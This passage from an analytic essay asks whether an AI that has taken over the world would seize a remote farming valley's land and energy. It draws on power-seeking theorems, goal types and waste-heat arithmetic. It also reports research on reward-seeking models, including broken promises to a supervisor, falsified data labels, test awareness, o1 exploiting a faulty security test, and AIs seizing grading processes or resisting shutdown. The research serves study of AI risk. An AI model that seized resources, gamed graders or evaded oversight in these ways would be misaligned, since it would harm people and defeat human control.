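Damage to h doesn't lower this agent's utility, so it burns all four symbols. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that if the other regions together contain at least as many 0s as h has symbols, the agent burns everything in h, or everything but one symbol.

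The condition about the 0s matters because if a had started as 1100, the agent could have completed it by burning two of h's symbols and would have had no use for the other two. An AI with a bounded goal might likewise stop before taking everything.

Now suppose the agent cares about h and gives it a weight of w, while a again starts as 0000 and keeps its weight of 1. Burning all of h still gains the agent 2 points in a, but the agent now loses 4w points in h. It burns h if w is less than one half, as Theorem 3 predicts, and leaves h unchanged if w is more than one half. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore overstate slightly when they write that, whatever its values, the agent does not leave h alone.

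In this case, though, h is spared only because it already looks the way the agent wants. Suppose instead that h starts as 1010, where the 1s are fields and the 0s are forest, and the people there want to keep both. The agent values only 1s. Even if h is the only region it cares about, it can burn one 0 and use the energy to turn the other into a 1. Region h then ends as 1X11, with three 1s instead of two and no forest. With energy from an uninhabited region, the agent could turn all of h into 1111.

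Giving h a higher weight would not help the people of the forest, because the agent would gain even more by replacing it. Similarly, an AI that cared strongly about a region's grain output might clear the forest where a hunting people lived. To protect them, it would have to care about something close to what they want.

### The objection that resources are plentiful elsewhere

The physicist Frank Tipler argues, in Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), that AIs would have no reason to be violent toward humans. People can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs could expand into the whole universe. Tipler expects them to leave the Earth for good, as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley where it began.

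Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an AI could use resources from both Earth and space, though they accept that it might find far more energy in space and that computers might be easier to run and cool there. Whether it takes the Earth's resources depends on whether they are worth more to it than the resources it would use to take them. A richer supply elsewhere does not change that unless it leaves the AI with nothing more to gain. They think it would be hard to show that the Earth's resources are not worth taking, given how readily humans have drawn a surplus from them.

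Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, works out what sparing the Earth would cost. He imagines an AI surrounding the sun with a shell of collectors, known as a Dyson shell, and asks what it would lose by leaving a gap for the light that falls on the Earth. The Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius, and at the Earth's distance d the sun's light is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

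πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d²

With a radius of 6.4 million metres and a distance of 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Yudkowsky compares this with the wealth of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with $170 billion. The same share of his fortune is about $77. A stranger could not expect Arnault to send him $77 just because Arnault would hardly miss it. Arnault would also need a reason to send it. Even if he spent his whole fortune $77 at a time on random things, he would run out before making three billion payments, and there are far more than three billion things to spend $77 on.

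The analogy is a good reply to the claim that the size of the solar system alone would protect people. Yudkowsky points out that an AI that wanted people alive would not need a large solar system. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. People's survival therefore depends on whether the AI wants to keep them alive at all.

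But $77 is so little that many rich people would give it to a cause they cared about only slightly, and an AI that cared slightly about people might likewise leave the gap in its shell. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes this objection in a comment on Soares's post. He guesses that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a tiny preference for or against their survival would matter more than that gain. Soares replies that his post covers only a completely indifferent AI.

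A Dyson shell would also come late in any such story. An AI that had just taken over would already have farmland, ore and power stations within reach on Earth, but it would have to build rockets before it could use an asteroid. Christiano finds it more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate than that people would die in the shadow of a Dyson shell. The abundance of resources in space would do little to protect a farming valley if the AI needed that land to build the industry that would get it into space.

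### The objection from trade

Another objection is that an AI would do better to trade with people than to rob them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss two writers who make this objection. J. Storrs Hall suggested in 2007 that powerful AIs would behave ethically to gain from trade and comparative advantage. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal, so intelligent systems would have to become ethical.

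Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries:

| Country | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. With trade, Freedonia can make 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania can make 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia can swap 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Each country still gets what it wants, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that was better than people at everything could still gain by buying some things from them.

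The calculation compares trading with working alone, but leaves out the option of taking Sylvania's land. Suppose the farmers in the sunny valley can sell the AI grain worth one unit of energy a year, while solar panels on their fields would yield a hundred. The AI would gain from buying the grain, but far more from taking the fields. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Europeans in the Americas. Trade with Native Americans could be profitable, but their labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on.

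*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that trade makes people secure only if they already have some protection against theft. In its example, a person can make a hundred cat videos a day, and an AI could use the same resources far more productively. If the world lasted only one day, the AI would try to seize the person's resources even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. An even smaller chance would be enough if the world lasted longer or the AI were more efficient.

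Even if nobody takes anything by force, comparative advantage does not guarantee anyone a living. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage determines which tasks people should do to maximise total output, but not how much they will earn. Horses could still do some work after cars arrived, but it was often worth less than their keep, and their numbers fell. Low wages would be most dangerous for people who have to buy their food. A community that feeds itself could get by without wages, but it would still need to keep its land.

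However, trade could protect people for a time. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades as long as trade brings it more than force would. They think trade is a reasonable expectation only while the AI is not much more powerful than all of humanity.

### The limits of the model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe their theorems as mathematically easy and say they will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. They also list several ways the model is unrealistic.

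In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent always finds the best possible plan, which would require it to be nearly omniscient. Real systems use approximations and can miss opportunities. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect a powerful enough system to take a region's resources if it could work out how, but the level of ability at which this would begin can't be derived from the model. The agent also stands outside the world it acts on, so its destruction or self-improvement can be represented only crudely. Finally, the model's regions are independent, whereas real regions have no sharp borders, and smoke from a factory drifts into the next valley.

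The model also handles rivals poorly, because it can include other agents only if the main agent can predict how they will respond. Rivals could protect people, since one AI might leave a valley alone because another would punish it for seizing the land. But Christiano argues that a conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI that grew a few days faster than its rival could end up with a much larger share of everything, so it might take resources from people to grow faster.

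### Thorstad's criticism

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) questions whether theorems of this kind support fears of an AI catastrophe. He distinguishes the claim that power or resources would help an agent achieve a goal from the claim that the agent will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. A catastrophe would also require the agent to pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future.

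Thorstad finds Theorems 1 and 2 plausible but unsurprising. He agrees that an AI that cared nothing for people would treat them badly, just as he grinds coffee beans with little concern for their welfare. But he argues that this does not show that many AIs would care nothing for people.

Theorem 3 covers agents that are not indifferent, but Thorstad replies that everyone sometimes moves resources from one place to another, and that the theorem does not show the transfers would be catastrophic. Someone has to set the weights in the Bit Universe, and human designers would presumably give a large weight to the region where people live. The agent would then move resources into that region instead of out of it.

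Thorstad also suggests simple safeguards. Designers could have the AI estimate the probability that humans would judge an action not to be catastrophic, and multiply the action's value by that probability or by its square. An action worth 100 points with a 10 per cent chance of being judged not catastrophic would then count for only 10 points, or 1 point if the AI squares the probability. The AI would prefer a harmless action worth 20 points. Thorstad accepts that much could be said in reply. One difficulty is that the safeguard works only if the AI estimates the probability honestly and keeps applying the safeguard once nobody can correct the AI.

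Thorstad also objects that the theorems treat AIs as wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to see the reasons against doing so. Existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, so he thinks nobody should simply assume that a superintelligence would not understand that disempowering humanity is wrong. He accepts that an AI might understand this and not be moved by it, but he wants an argument that it would be unmoved.

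Thorstad's criticism weakens the prediction that AI will cause a catastrophe more than it weakens the resource view's claim about an indifferent AI. In his comparison with coffee beans, he accepts that such an AI would take what it could use. His suggestion about weights is also less reassuring than it seems, because a large weight helps people only if the AI values the region in roughly the way they do, as the example of fields and forest shows. Thorstad answers that the theorems do not establish that human preferences are too complicated for an AI to share. He is right, so anyone who makes the resource argument needs separate evidence that an AI would be indifferent or would value the wrong things.

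### Would AI agents seek power by default?

The philosopher Christian Tarsney reaches a more mixed verdict in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney drops the regions and resource rules of the earlier model and asks more generally whether someone who knew nothing about an agent's final goals could still predict that it would choose a more powerful position over a less powerful one.

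Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about or make more or less likely. He then imagines an agent with randomly chosen goals, which is no more likely to favour one outcome than another. If one position lets the agent do everything a second position does and something more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it. Having more money or energy might come close to extending its abilities in this way, though Tarsney says the comparison involves a good deal of idealisation.

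Real choices are rarely so clear, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no way of ranking positions by power can predict the likelier choice in every case. For example, an agent might face a choice between two positions, with four possible outcomes. In the first position, it can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one sixth.

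An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one prefers the first position, where it is certain of a good outcome, to the second, where its chance is five in six. An agent that wants just one of the four outcomes prefers the second position, where its chance is one half instead of one third. Nobody could say which position an agent was more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals.

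The prediction is stronger for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes with certainty. No other position could serve its goals better, whatever they were. Nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive, so most agents would want it unless they already expected to do very well without it or trying to get it would set their goals back severely. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting how an AI would behave in a world of many competing powers, like the present one.

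Tarsney does not argue that real AIs' goals will resemble random ones, or that people will find it hard to give AIs good goals. He also leaves open how far gaining power means taking it from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever another suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. Parties come into conflict over power when they want different things and will not give way, as when an AI wants a valley for solar panels and a village wants to farm it.

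Tarsney's prediction is strongest when an AI stands to gain absolute power, and a takeover would come close to that. But an AI that already controlled the world would gain almost no further power by taking one more valley. Whether it took the valley would depend on whether the land, energy or materials there would help it achieve its final goal.

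## Which AI goals lead to taking land, energy and materials

We cannot infer an AI's goals from its intelligence. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", as Tarsney summarises it, is that intelligence has no intrinsic relationship to final goals. A superintelligence's goal might be to cover the planet with computers or to keep one garden tidy.

To compare goals, imagine a largely self-sufficient community of 300 people farming a remote river valley. An AI has already taken over the rest of the world and could clear the valley at any time. Unless its goal concerns people, it is indifferent to what happens to the farmers.

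### Open-ended and bounded goals

A goal is open-ended if more resources always help to achieve it. An AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible will never run out of primes, and every extra computer helps it find them faster. It would take a valley where people live without digital systems if the land was more useful to it than the resources needed to clear it.

Diminishing returns would not save the farmers. Suppose the AI's score is the square root of the number of computers it runs. Adding three computers doubles the score if the AI has one, but barely changes it if the AI has a million. The AI still gains something, and has no reason to forgo it. Diminishing returns do make an AI more cautious about risking what it already has, and make it easier for another motive, such as slight concern for people, to outweigh the gain.

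If an AI's goal is bounded, the farmers' safety depends on how many resources the goal requires. An AI that wanted to print a million copies of a book could use existing presses and paper mills. But *Can the AI be satisfied*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a goal can be satisfiable without being easy to satisfy. An AI that needed the resources of a few solar systems would still start on Earth, and its simplest first step might be to dig up the planet.

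The same article warns that even a satisfiable AI might see people as a threat, because they could build a rival superintelligence. The valley's farmers, who have no computers, are among the people least able to build a rival, so an AI that attacked only potential competitors would probably leave them alone.

Most agents want more than one thing. People want enough oxygen and then stop thinking about it, but few would turn down an easy chance to become much richer. If an AI has even one wish that it can never fully satisfy, its surplus resources go to that wish, however weak it is. For example, suppose an AI scores its results as

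U = min(x, 10) + 0.000001y

where x is the energy it spends on a bounded goal and y is the energy it spends on an open-ended one. The first term stops rising once x reaches 10. The AI spends its first 10 units of energy on the bounded goal, where each unit counts a million times as much. Every further unit goes to the open-ended goal, so the AI would still gain from putting solar panels in the valley.

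Yudkowsky expects training to produce goals with many pieces, at least one of which would always benefit from a little more energy. He also thinks training is more likely to produce a goal about the whole world than one with limits on space, time and effort, because the goal without limits is simpler. Many people seem content with very little, but he argues that their modest lives do not show what they would do if they could easily have the universe, since nobody has offered it to them.

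### Goals limited in place or time

An AI might care only about one place, such as a lake it wants to keep clear. If the valley's river carries manure into that lake, the AI has a reason to stop the farming. If the lake is on another continent, the valley matters to the AI only as a source of supplies, and keeping a lake clear does not take many. The farmers would then be in danger mainly if the AI wanted to protect the lake forever, which could take far more resources than cleaning it.

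An AI with a short time horizon has less use for land. Solar panels take time to produce as much energy as went into making them, so an AI whose goal ends next week has no reason to build any. It could still gain by stripping the land, because Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that the living matter on an average square metre holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. With only a week left, the AI would get more energy from burning a forest than from collecting the sunlight that fell there. But existing power stations would be a much easier source of energy than a remote valley.

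Other goals have no deadline, but results count for less the later they come. Suppose a solar plant takes one unit of energy to build and returns half a unit at the end of each year for 30 years. If each year of waiting halves the value an AI places on energy, the plant's total output is worth just under half a unit to it now, so it doesn't build the plant. If each year of waiting reduces the value by only a tenth, the same output is worth about 4.3 units, so the AI builds the plant.

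Impatience can also make things worse for the farmers. An AI might be able to get most of its energy from space, but have to start a year later if it left the Earth's land alone. If it were impatient, that delay might reduce the value of everything it hopes to achieve by a tenth. For a much more patient AI, the loss might be only a billionth, although an AI completely indifferent to the farmers would not accept even that to spare them. The most dangerous AI for the farmers may be one that is willing to wait for power stations to be built, but not to wait longer so that they can be built elsewhere.

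### Goals of receiving reward or approval

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. A grader, often an automated program, scores a system's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The system might develop the goal of getting high scores for their own sake.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several goals of this kind. An AI that wants a high score on its current task has a short time horizon and little use for land. The same is probably true of one that wants training to reinforce each of its actions. An AI that wants companies to deploy it could want far more land, energy and materials, because it might want as many copies of itself running as possible.

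*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers could simply give some of these AIs what they want, since a high score takes almost nothing to provide. It accepts that this would stop working once the AIs were vastly more powerful than humanity. Such an AI would no longer depend on its developers for a score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, warn that a reward-seeking AI might, in the extreme case, try to seize the grading process. If it succeeded, it would then have its control of that process to guard.

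An AI might instead want approval from the people who rate its answers. The farmers have never rated any, so this AI could be as indifferent to them as one that wanted prime numbers.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that trained agents will not generally come to value reward above all else. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens its habits of recognising rubbish and putting it away, so the robot may end up wanting tidy rooms instead of reward. The danger to people living apart from digital systems would then depend on how many rooms the robot wanted to tidy.

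### Goals of having little effect, and goals about people

An AI that wanted to have little effect on the world should leave the valley alone if it compares the world with how things would have gone without it. If it instead compares the world with how things stood on one particular day, it may resist any change, and could stop the farmers from clearing a new field.

An AI that does no more than a task needs may also be hard to build. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from If Anyone Builds It, imagines an international project that penalises an AI in training for doing more than that. It predicts that the training would produce only a superficial fix, which would fail once the AI became a superintelligence. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, from the same source, adds that passivity conflicts with usefulness. These claims are forecasts rather than experimental results.

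A goal that concerns everyone would include the farmers, however remote they were. An AI trying to rid all humans of malaria might treat them, drain their wetlands or move them somewhere drier. An AI trying to watch every human would have to send cameras to the valley because nobody there carries a phone, so avoiding digital systems would draw its attention. Depending on the goal, an AI could look after the farmers or kill them.

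| What the AI wants | Likely result for the farming community | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| As much of something as possible | Loses its land | Taking the land costs more than it yields |
| A fixed amount of something | Keeps its land if the amount is small | The AI keeps spending to be surer of success, or has another, open-ended wish |
| One place kept in a certain state | Keeps its land if it lives far from that place | The AI wants to guard the place for ever |
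| Results within a short time | Keeps its land | The AI strips the land for fuel or materials |
| Reward or approval | Keeps its land if the AI cares only about its current task | The AI wants to secure its rewards for the future |
| Little effect on the world | Keeps its land | The AI tries to prevent change of any kind |
| Something about people | Depends on what the AI wants for people | The goal covers only some people, such as the AI's users |

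### An AI that guards one number

Suppose an AI's only goal is to keep a number in one computer high. It sets the number to the highest value the computer can hold, and a small solar panel can supply enough electricity to keep it there. If the goal concerns only the present moment, the AI has no reason to take more land, energy or materials.

But the AI's goal is for the number to *stay* high, and many things could interfere, including a power failure, a flood, a rival AI or a person who pulls out the plug. *Can the AI be satisfied* discusses a similar case, an AI whose goal is for one particular car to be red. It could still spend energy on making extra sure that the car was red, and on defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue.

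The longer the AI wants to keep the number high, the more protection it needs. If it wants a 99 per cent chance of success over one year, it can accept a 1 in 100 risk of failure. For the same chance over a million years, it has to reduce the yearly risk to about 1 in 100 million. A locked room and a spare battery might be enough for one year, but a million years might require protection against asteroids and control over anyone who could build a rival AI.

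Still, more resources do not always make a computer safer. Every extra machine can break down or catch fire, and a large army might provoke an attack that a hidden bunker would avoid. A careful AI might conclude that expanding further would increase the risk to its number. It would then leave the farmers alone, unless their valley was a good location for the bunker.

The farmers are therefore fairly safe if the AI cares about the number only for a short time, or if more equipment would add to the risk. They are in danger if it cares forever and can always reduce the risk a little further. But by that stage, taking the valley would reduce the risk only minutely, so even a weak motive for leaving the farmers alone might be enough to spare them.

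### An AI that makes exactly a million paperclips

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses an AI that has to make exactly a million paperclips. He argues that even after making a million, it could never be completely certain that it had succeeded, because it might have miscounted or one of its sensors might be faulty. If it aims for the highest possible chance of success, it has a reason to keep counting and inspecting the clips, and to build more computers to work out how it could be wrong.

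Suppose the AI scores 1 if there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise, so its expected score equals its chance of success. If it starts with a 1 in 100 chance of having made the wrong number, and each check, with any corrections, cuts that chance by a factor of 100, the chance of error after five checks is 1 in a trillion. A sixth check would still raise the expected score, so the AI carries it out. It also builds computers in the valley if they would reduce the remaining chance of error at all.

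Even a small penalty for effort would change this. Suppose each check carries a penalty equal to a billionth of the value the AI places on success. The fourth check reduces the chance of error by about 1 in 100 million, which outweighs the penalty. A fifth would reduce it by only about 1 in 10 billion, so the AI stops after four. But this would protect the valley only if the penalty also covered work by any machines the AI built.

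A satisficing agent accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. If a 99 per cent chance of success is good enough, it can make the paperclips and stop without checking the result.

However, covering the valley with computers and recounting the clips for ever would also give at least a 99 per cent chance of success, so a satisficer has no preference between that plan and the modest one. *Can we just make it lazy?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that a superintelligence might find building a harder-working AI just as easy as doing a job itself. Yudkowsky likewise says that a lazy person's laziest option might be to build servants who are not lazy.

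This shows that a satisficer might build a dangerous AI, but not that it would. Much depends on the order in which it considers plans. If the goal is to make a million paperclips, building an ordinary factory is surely easier than building another AI. For a task such as curing cancer, building another AI might be the easiest plan that works.

Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues instead that AIs would not want to make themselves more capable. A satisficer, an AI that wants only a set amount of something, might hesitate partly because a more capable successor could exceed that amount, for example by making two million paperclips. The satisficer would have to ensure that its successor shared its goal, which is the same problem that human developers face with AI.

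### Whether the most expansive AI decides

Even if one AI left the valley alone, another might take it. Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would call this a failure and build another AI. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or some other company would carry on. He concludes that AI development will not naturally produce only easygoing superintelligences.

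A single exception could matter. Suppose 100 AIs begin with equal resources. Ninety-nine never grow, and one doubles its resources every year. After seven years, that one has 128 times what it started with, more than the other 99 combined.

Yudkowsky also argues that companies will favour AIs that "go hard", because persistence solves difficult problems. His example is a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The program had failed to start because of a fault in the test, but o1 found another weakness that let it start the program. It then made the program output the text.

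That is good evidence of persistence, but weak evidence of a lasting drive to acquire resources. The model was trying to finish one task, which did not require a growing supply of electricity. Companies have much more reason to want an AI that works hard on the jobs they give it than one that keeps acquiring resources after the job is done. Yudkowsky's argument works only if the training that produces persistence also produces open-ended goals, which is plausible but unproven.

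The calculation also assumes that nobody stops the growing AI. At the start, the other 99 AIs hold 99 per cent of the resources and could easily act together against it. An AI that wanted to protect a lake would have a reason to join them if the growing AI threatened the lake, but it would have no reason of its own to protect the valley. The AIs might make peace by letting their rival take the valley if it left the lake alone. The farmers would benefit only if the others limited the rival's growth everywhere, or if one of them cared about the valley.

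People could also restrain an expansive AI. Yudkowsky himself says an international treaty to stop all development of superintelligence would be an answer. Before a takeover, people can refuse to build an AI. They can also shut down one that has begun to seize resources, if they notice in time and it hasn't made itself too hard to stop.

After a takeover, an AI with a modest goal might stop anyone from building a more ambitious one. If its goal is to protect a number stored on its computer, for example, it has a strong reason to do this, because a more ambitious AI might try to take that computer. Farmers who live apart from digital systems would then be protected from the rival by accident.

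Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most convincing when many companies or AIs compete and none can stop the others. It is much weaker if a single government, alliance or AI can prevent newcomers from expanding. The valley's fate then depends on the goals of whoever is in control.

### What is known about the goals of real models

Most of the recent evidence concerns reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward-hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, as when a boat in a computer game spins in circles to collect points. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would score well and acting on that reasoning. A model is seeking reward without hacking if it decides not to cheat only because a grader would probably catch it.

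Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research measured reward-seeking by giving models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which OpenAI's grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leaders preferred double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy used the marks it believed the grader preferred, the model was putting the grader's preferences ahead of its developers'.

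They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. The changes were much smaller in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and the company's leaders.

In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Whether the late version kept its promise depended much more on what it thought would earn reward than it did for the early version.

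The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues also stress that they studied a single training run and used mostly short programming tasks.

Their measure does not distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that uses reward to protect another goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. This difference could determine whether the farmers are spared, because a goal of high scores might take few resources to satisfy, while a hidden goal could be any of those in the table.

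Other researchers are trying to predict which traits will spread during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict how common a behaviour will become, based on how common it was before reinforcement learning and how much reward it brings. Small advantages can add up. If a behaviour appears in 1 answer in 1,000 and each round of training raises its odds by 1 per cent, it would appear in about 95 per cent of answers after 1,000 rounds, provided that advantage never changed. The Beam developers used their predictions to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting.

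Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common in training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model, which suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader rewards can help in nearly all programming exercises, while a trick that works in one is useless in most others.

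The same reasoning might apply to gathering resources if training tasks rewarded it. Apollo Research's *We Need A Science of Scheming* (2026) argues that longer tasks would reward it, because an AI that spends months on a research project benefits far more from extra computers than one that spends 20 minutes on a programming exercise. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurements of any model's goals.

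We can infer very little from this evidence about whether an AI would want ever more land and energy. Choosing quotation marks to please a grader is not evidence that a model wants to own a power station, and the experiments did not test what it would do with one. They also cannot show what a much more capable successor would want years later. An AI that had taken over the world would be in a very unfamiliar setting. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 training sequences for simpler agents and write that researchers still lack a principled understanding of how trained agents will behave in unfamiliar settings.

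Good behaviour in tests is not much more informative. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in only 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41 to 51 per cent of Astra's samples included a mention that it might be in a test. Apollo Research concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

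## How much an AI-run industry could take, and how fast

Even an AI with an unlimited demand for energy can take people's land only as fast as it can build on it. How soon it would reach a remote valley depends on how much industry it starts with and how quickly that industry doubles.

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, April 2026). That is an average of about 55 gigawatts over the year. The IEA projects that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026). At that rate, their electricity use would double in a little under five years.

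Electricity demand from all data centres grew by 17 per cent in 2025, and demand from those that focus on AI grew by 50 per cent, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. At 50 per cent a year, demand doubles about every 20 months. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that the world's total electricity demand will grow by 3.6 per cent in 2026.

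### Waste heat

A computer turns practically all of its electricity into heat. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface and over day and night, or roughly 120,000 terawatts in all. One per cent of that is 1,200 terawatts, or 2.4 watts per square metre. Data centres would reach it after a little over 14 doublings:

0.055 terawatts × 2^14.4 ≈ 1,200 terawatts

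After about 21 doublings they would release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun. At today's pace, the first point would come around 2094 and the second around 2126.

An extra 2.4 watts per square metre is a little under two thirds of the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives 2.7 watts per square metre for the human-caused greenhouse effect so far, and estimates that the waste heat from all the energy people use today comes to only 0.04.

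A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a small rise in temperature sheds a lot of extra heat. Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming can be written as

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + x)^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is the Earth's average temperature, 288 kelvin (15°C), and x is the waste heat as a share of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Doublings of data centres' 2025 power use |
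|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7°C | 14.4 |
| 9% | 6°C | 17.5 |
| 18% | 12°C | 18.6 |
| 72% | 42°C | 20.6 |
| 100% | 54°C | 21.1 |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6°C could cause global biodiversity to collapse, and that 12°C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans. At around 42°C, the planet might begin to lose much of its water. The formula probably underestimates the warming, because it leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. If doubling carbon dioxide warms the Earth by about 3°C, as is usually estimated, heat equal to 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight would eventually warm it by nearly 2°C.

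An AI would have its own reason to limit the heat, since computers are harder to cool in hot surroundings. But chips can run at temperatures that would kill a person, so an indifferent AI might keep building long after people could no longer survive.

These figures start from the energy used by data centres alone. People use about 20 terawatts in total, roughly 370 times as much as data centres do. An AI that had taken over every mine, factory and power station would therefore start eight and a half doublings ahead and need only about six more to reach 1 per cent.

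Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that AI could at first reduce the world's waste heat by making everything else more efficient. They say that finding the best routes for the world's 40,000 or so large ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing, while poor routes burn tens of thousands of extra tonnes of fuel. But even if AI eliminated all other human energy use, eight and a half doublings of data centres' energy use would cancel the gain. Zhu and Zhu expect heat from computing to exceed the savings if its growth is unconstrained.

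### Why solar panels add less heat but take land

Coal and nuclear power stations release energy that would otherwise have stayed in their fuel, and a fusion plant would do the same. A fusion plant that drove turbines might release about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, including the heat from using that electricity. Power beamed from space comes from sunlight that would have missed the Earth, so each unit adds at least one unit of heat.

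Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that would reach the Earth anyway. They add heat mainly because they reflect less light back into space than the ground they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that ideal panels, which would absorb all the sunlight that hits them and turn it all into electricity, would add only about 0.3 units of heat per unit of electricity.

Real panels turn most of the light they absorb straight into heat, so how much they warm the area depends heavily on how much sunlight the ground beneath them would have reflected. The figures in the table are for panels assumed to reflect 5 per cent of sunlight and turn 25 per cent into electricity.

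| Source of power | Heat added per unit of electricity |
|---|---|
| Panels on forest that reflected 15% of sunlight | 0.4 |
| Panels on farmland that reflected 20% | 0.6 |
| Panels on pale desert that reflected 35% | 1.2 |
| Power beamed from space | 1 or more |
| Fusion plant with turbines | about 3 |

Panels in a pale desert could therefore warm the Earth slightly more than beamed power would. Panels add the least heat on dark land such as fields and forests, where disconnected people tend to live.

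In Part 4 of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates that solar panels on all the Earth's land could deliver about 6,000 terawatts. Panels at a sunny site could deliver about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night.

At 40 watts per square metre, solar panels to power all the data centres of 2025 would cover about 1,400 square kilometres, less than Greater London. After ten doublings they would cover slightly more than the area of Peru. After 14 they would cover 15 per cent of the world's land, and after 16 about 60 per cent. A seventeenth doubling would need more land than there is. A farming community might notice nothing during the first 13 doublings and then lose its fields during the next four.

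### How fast industry could copy itself

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work, including building more machines. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He then applies John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. Suppose a group of factories, with its robots and power stations, can build a complete copy of itself in a year. If all its output goes into copying, the group doubles every year.

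Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double roughly once a year using American production methods from 2017. If it spent half its output on things other than growth, it would double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years, because solar power requires so much equipment.

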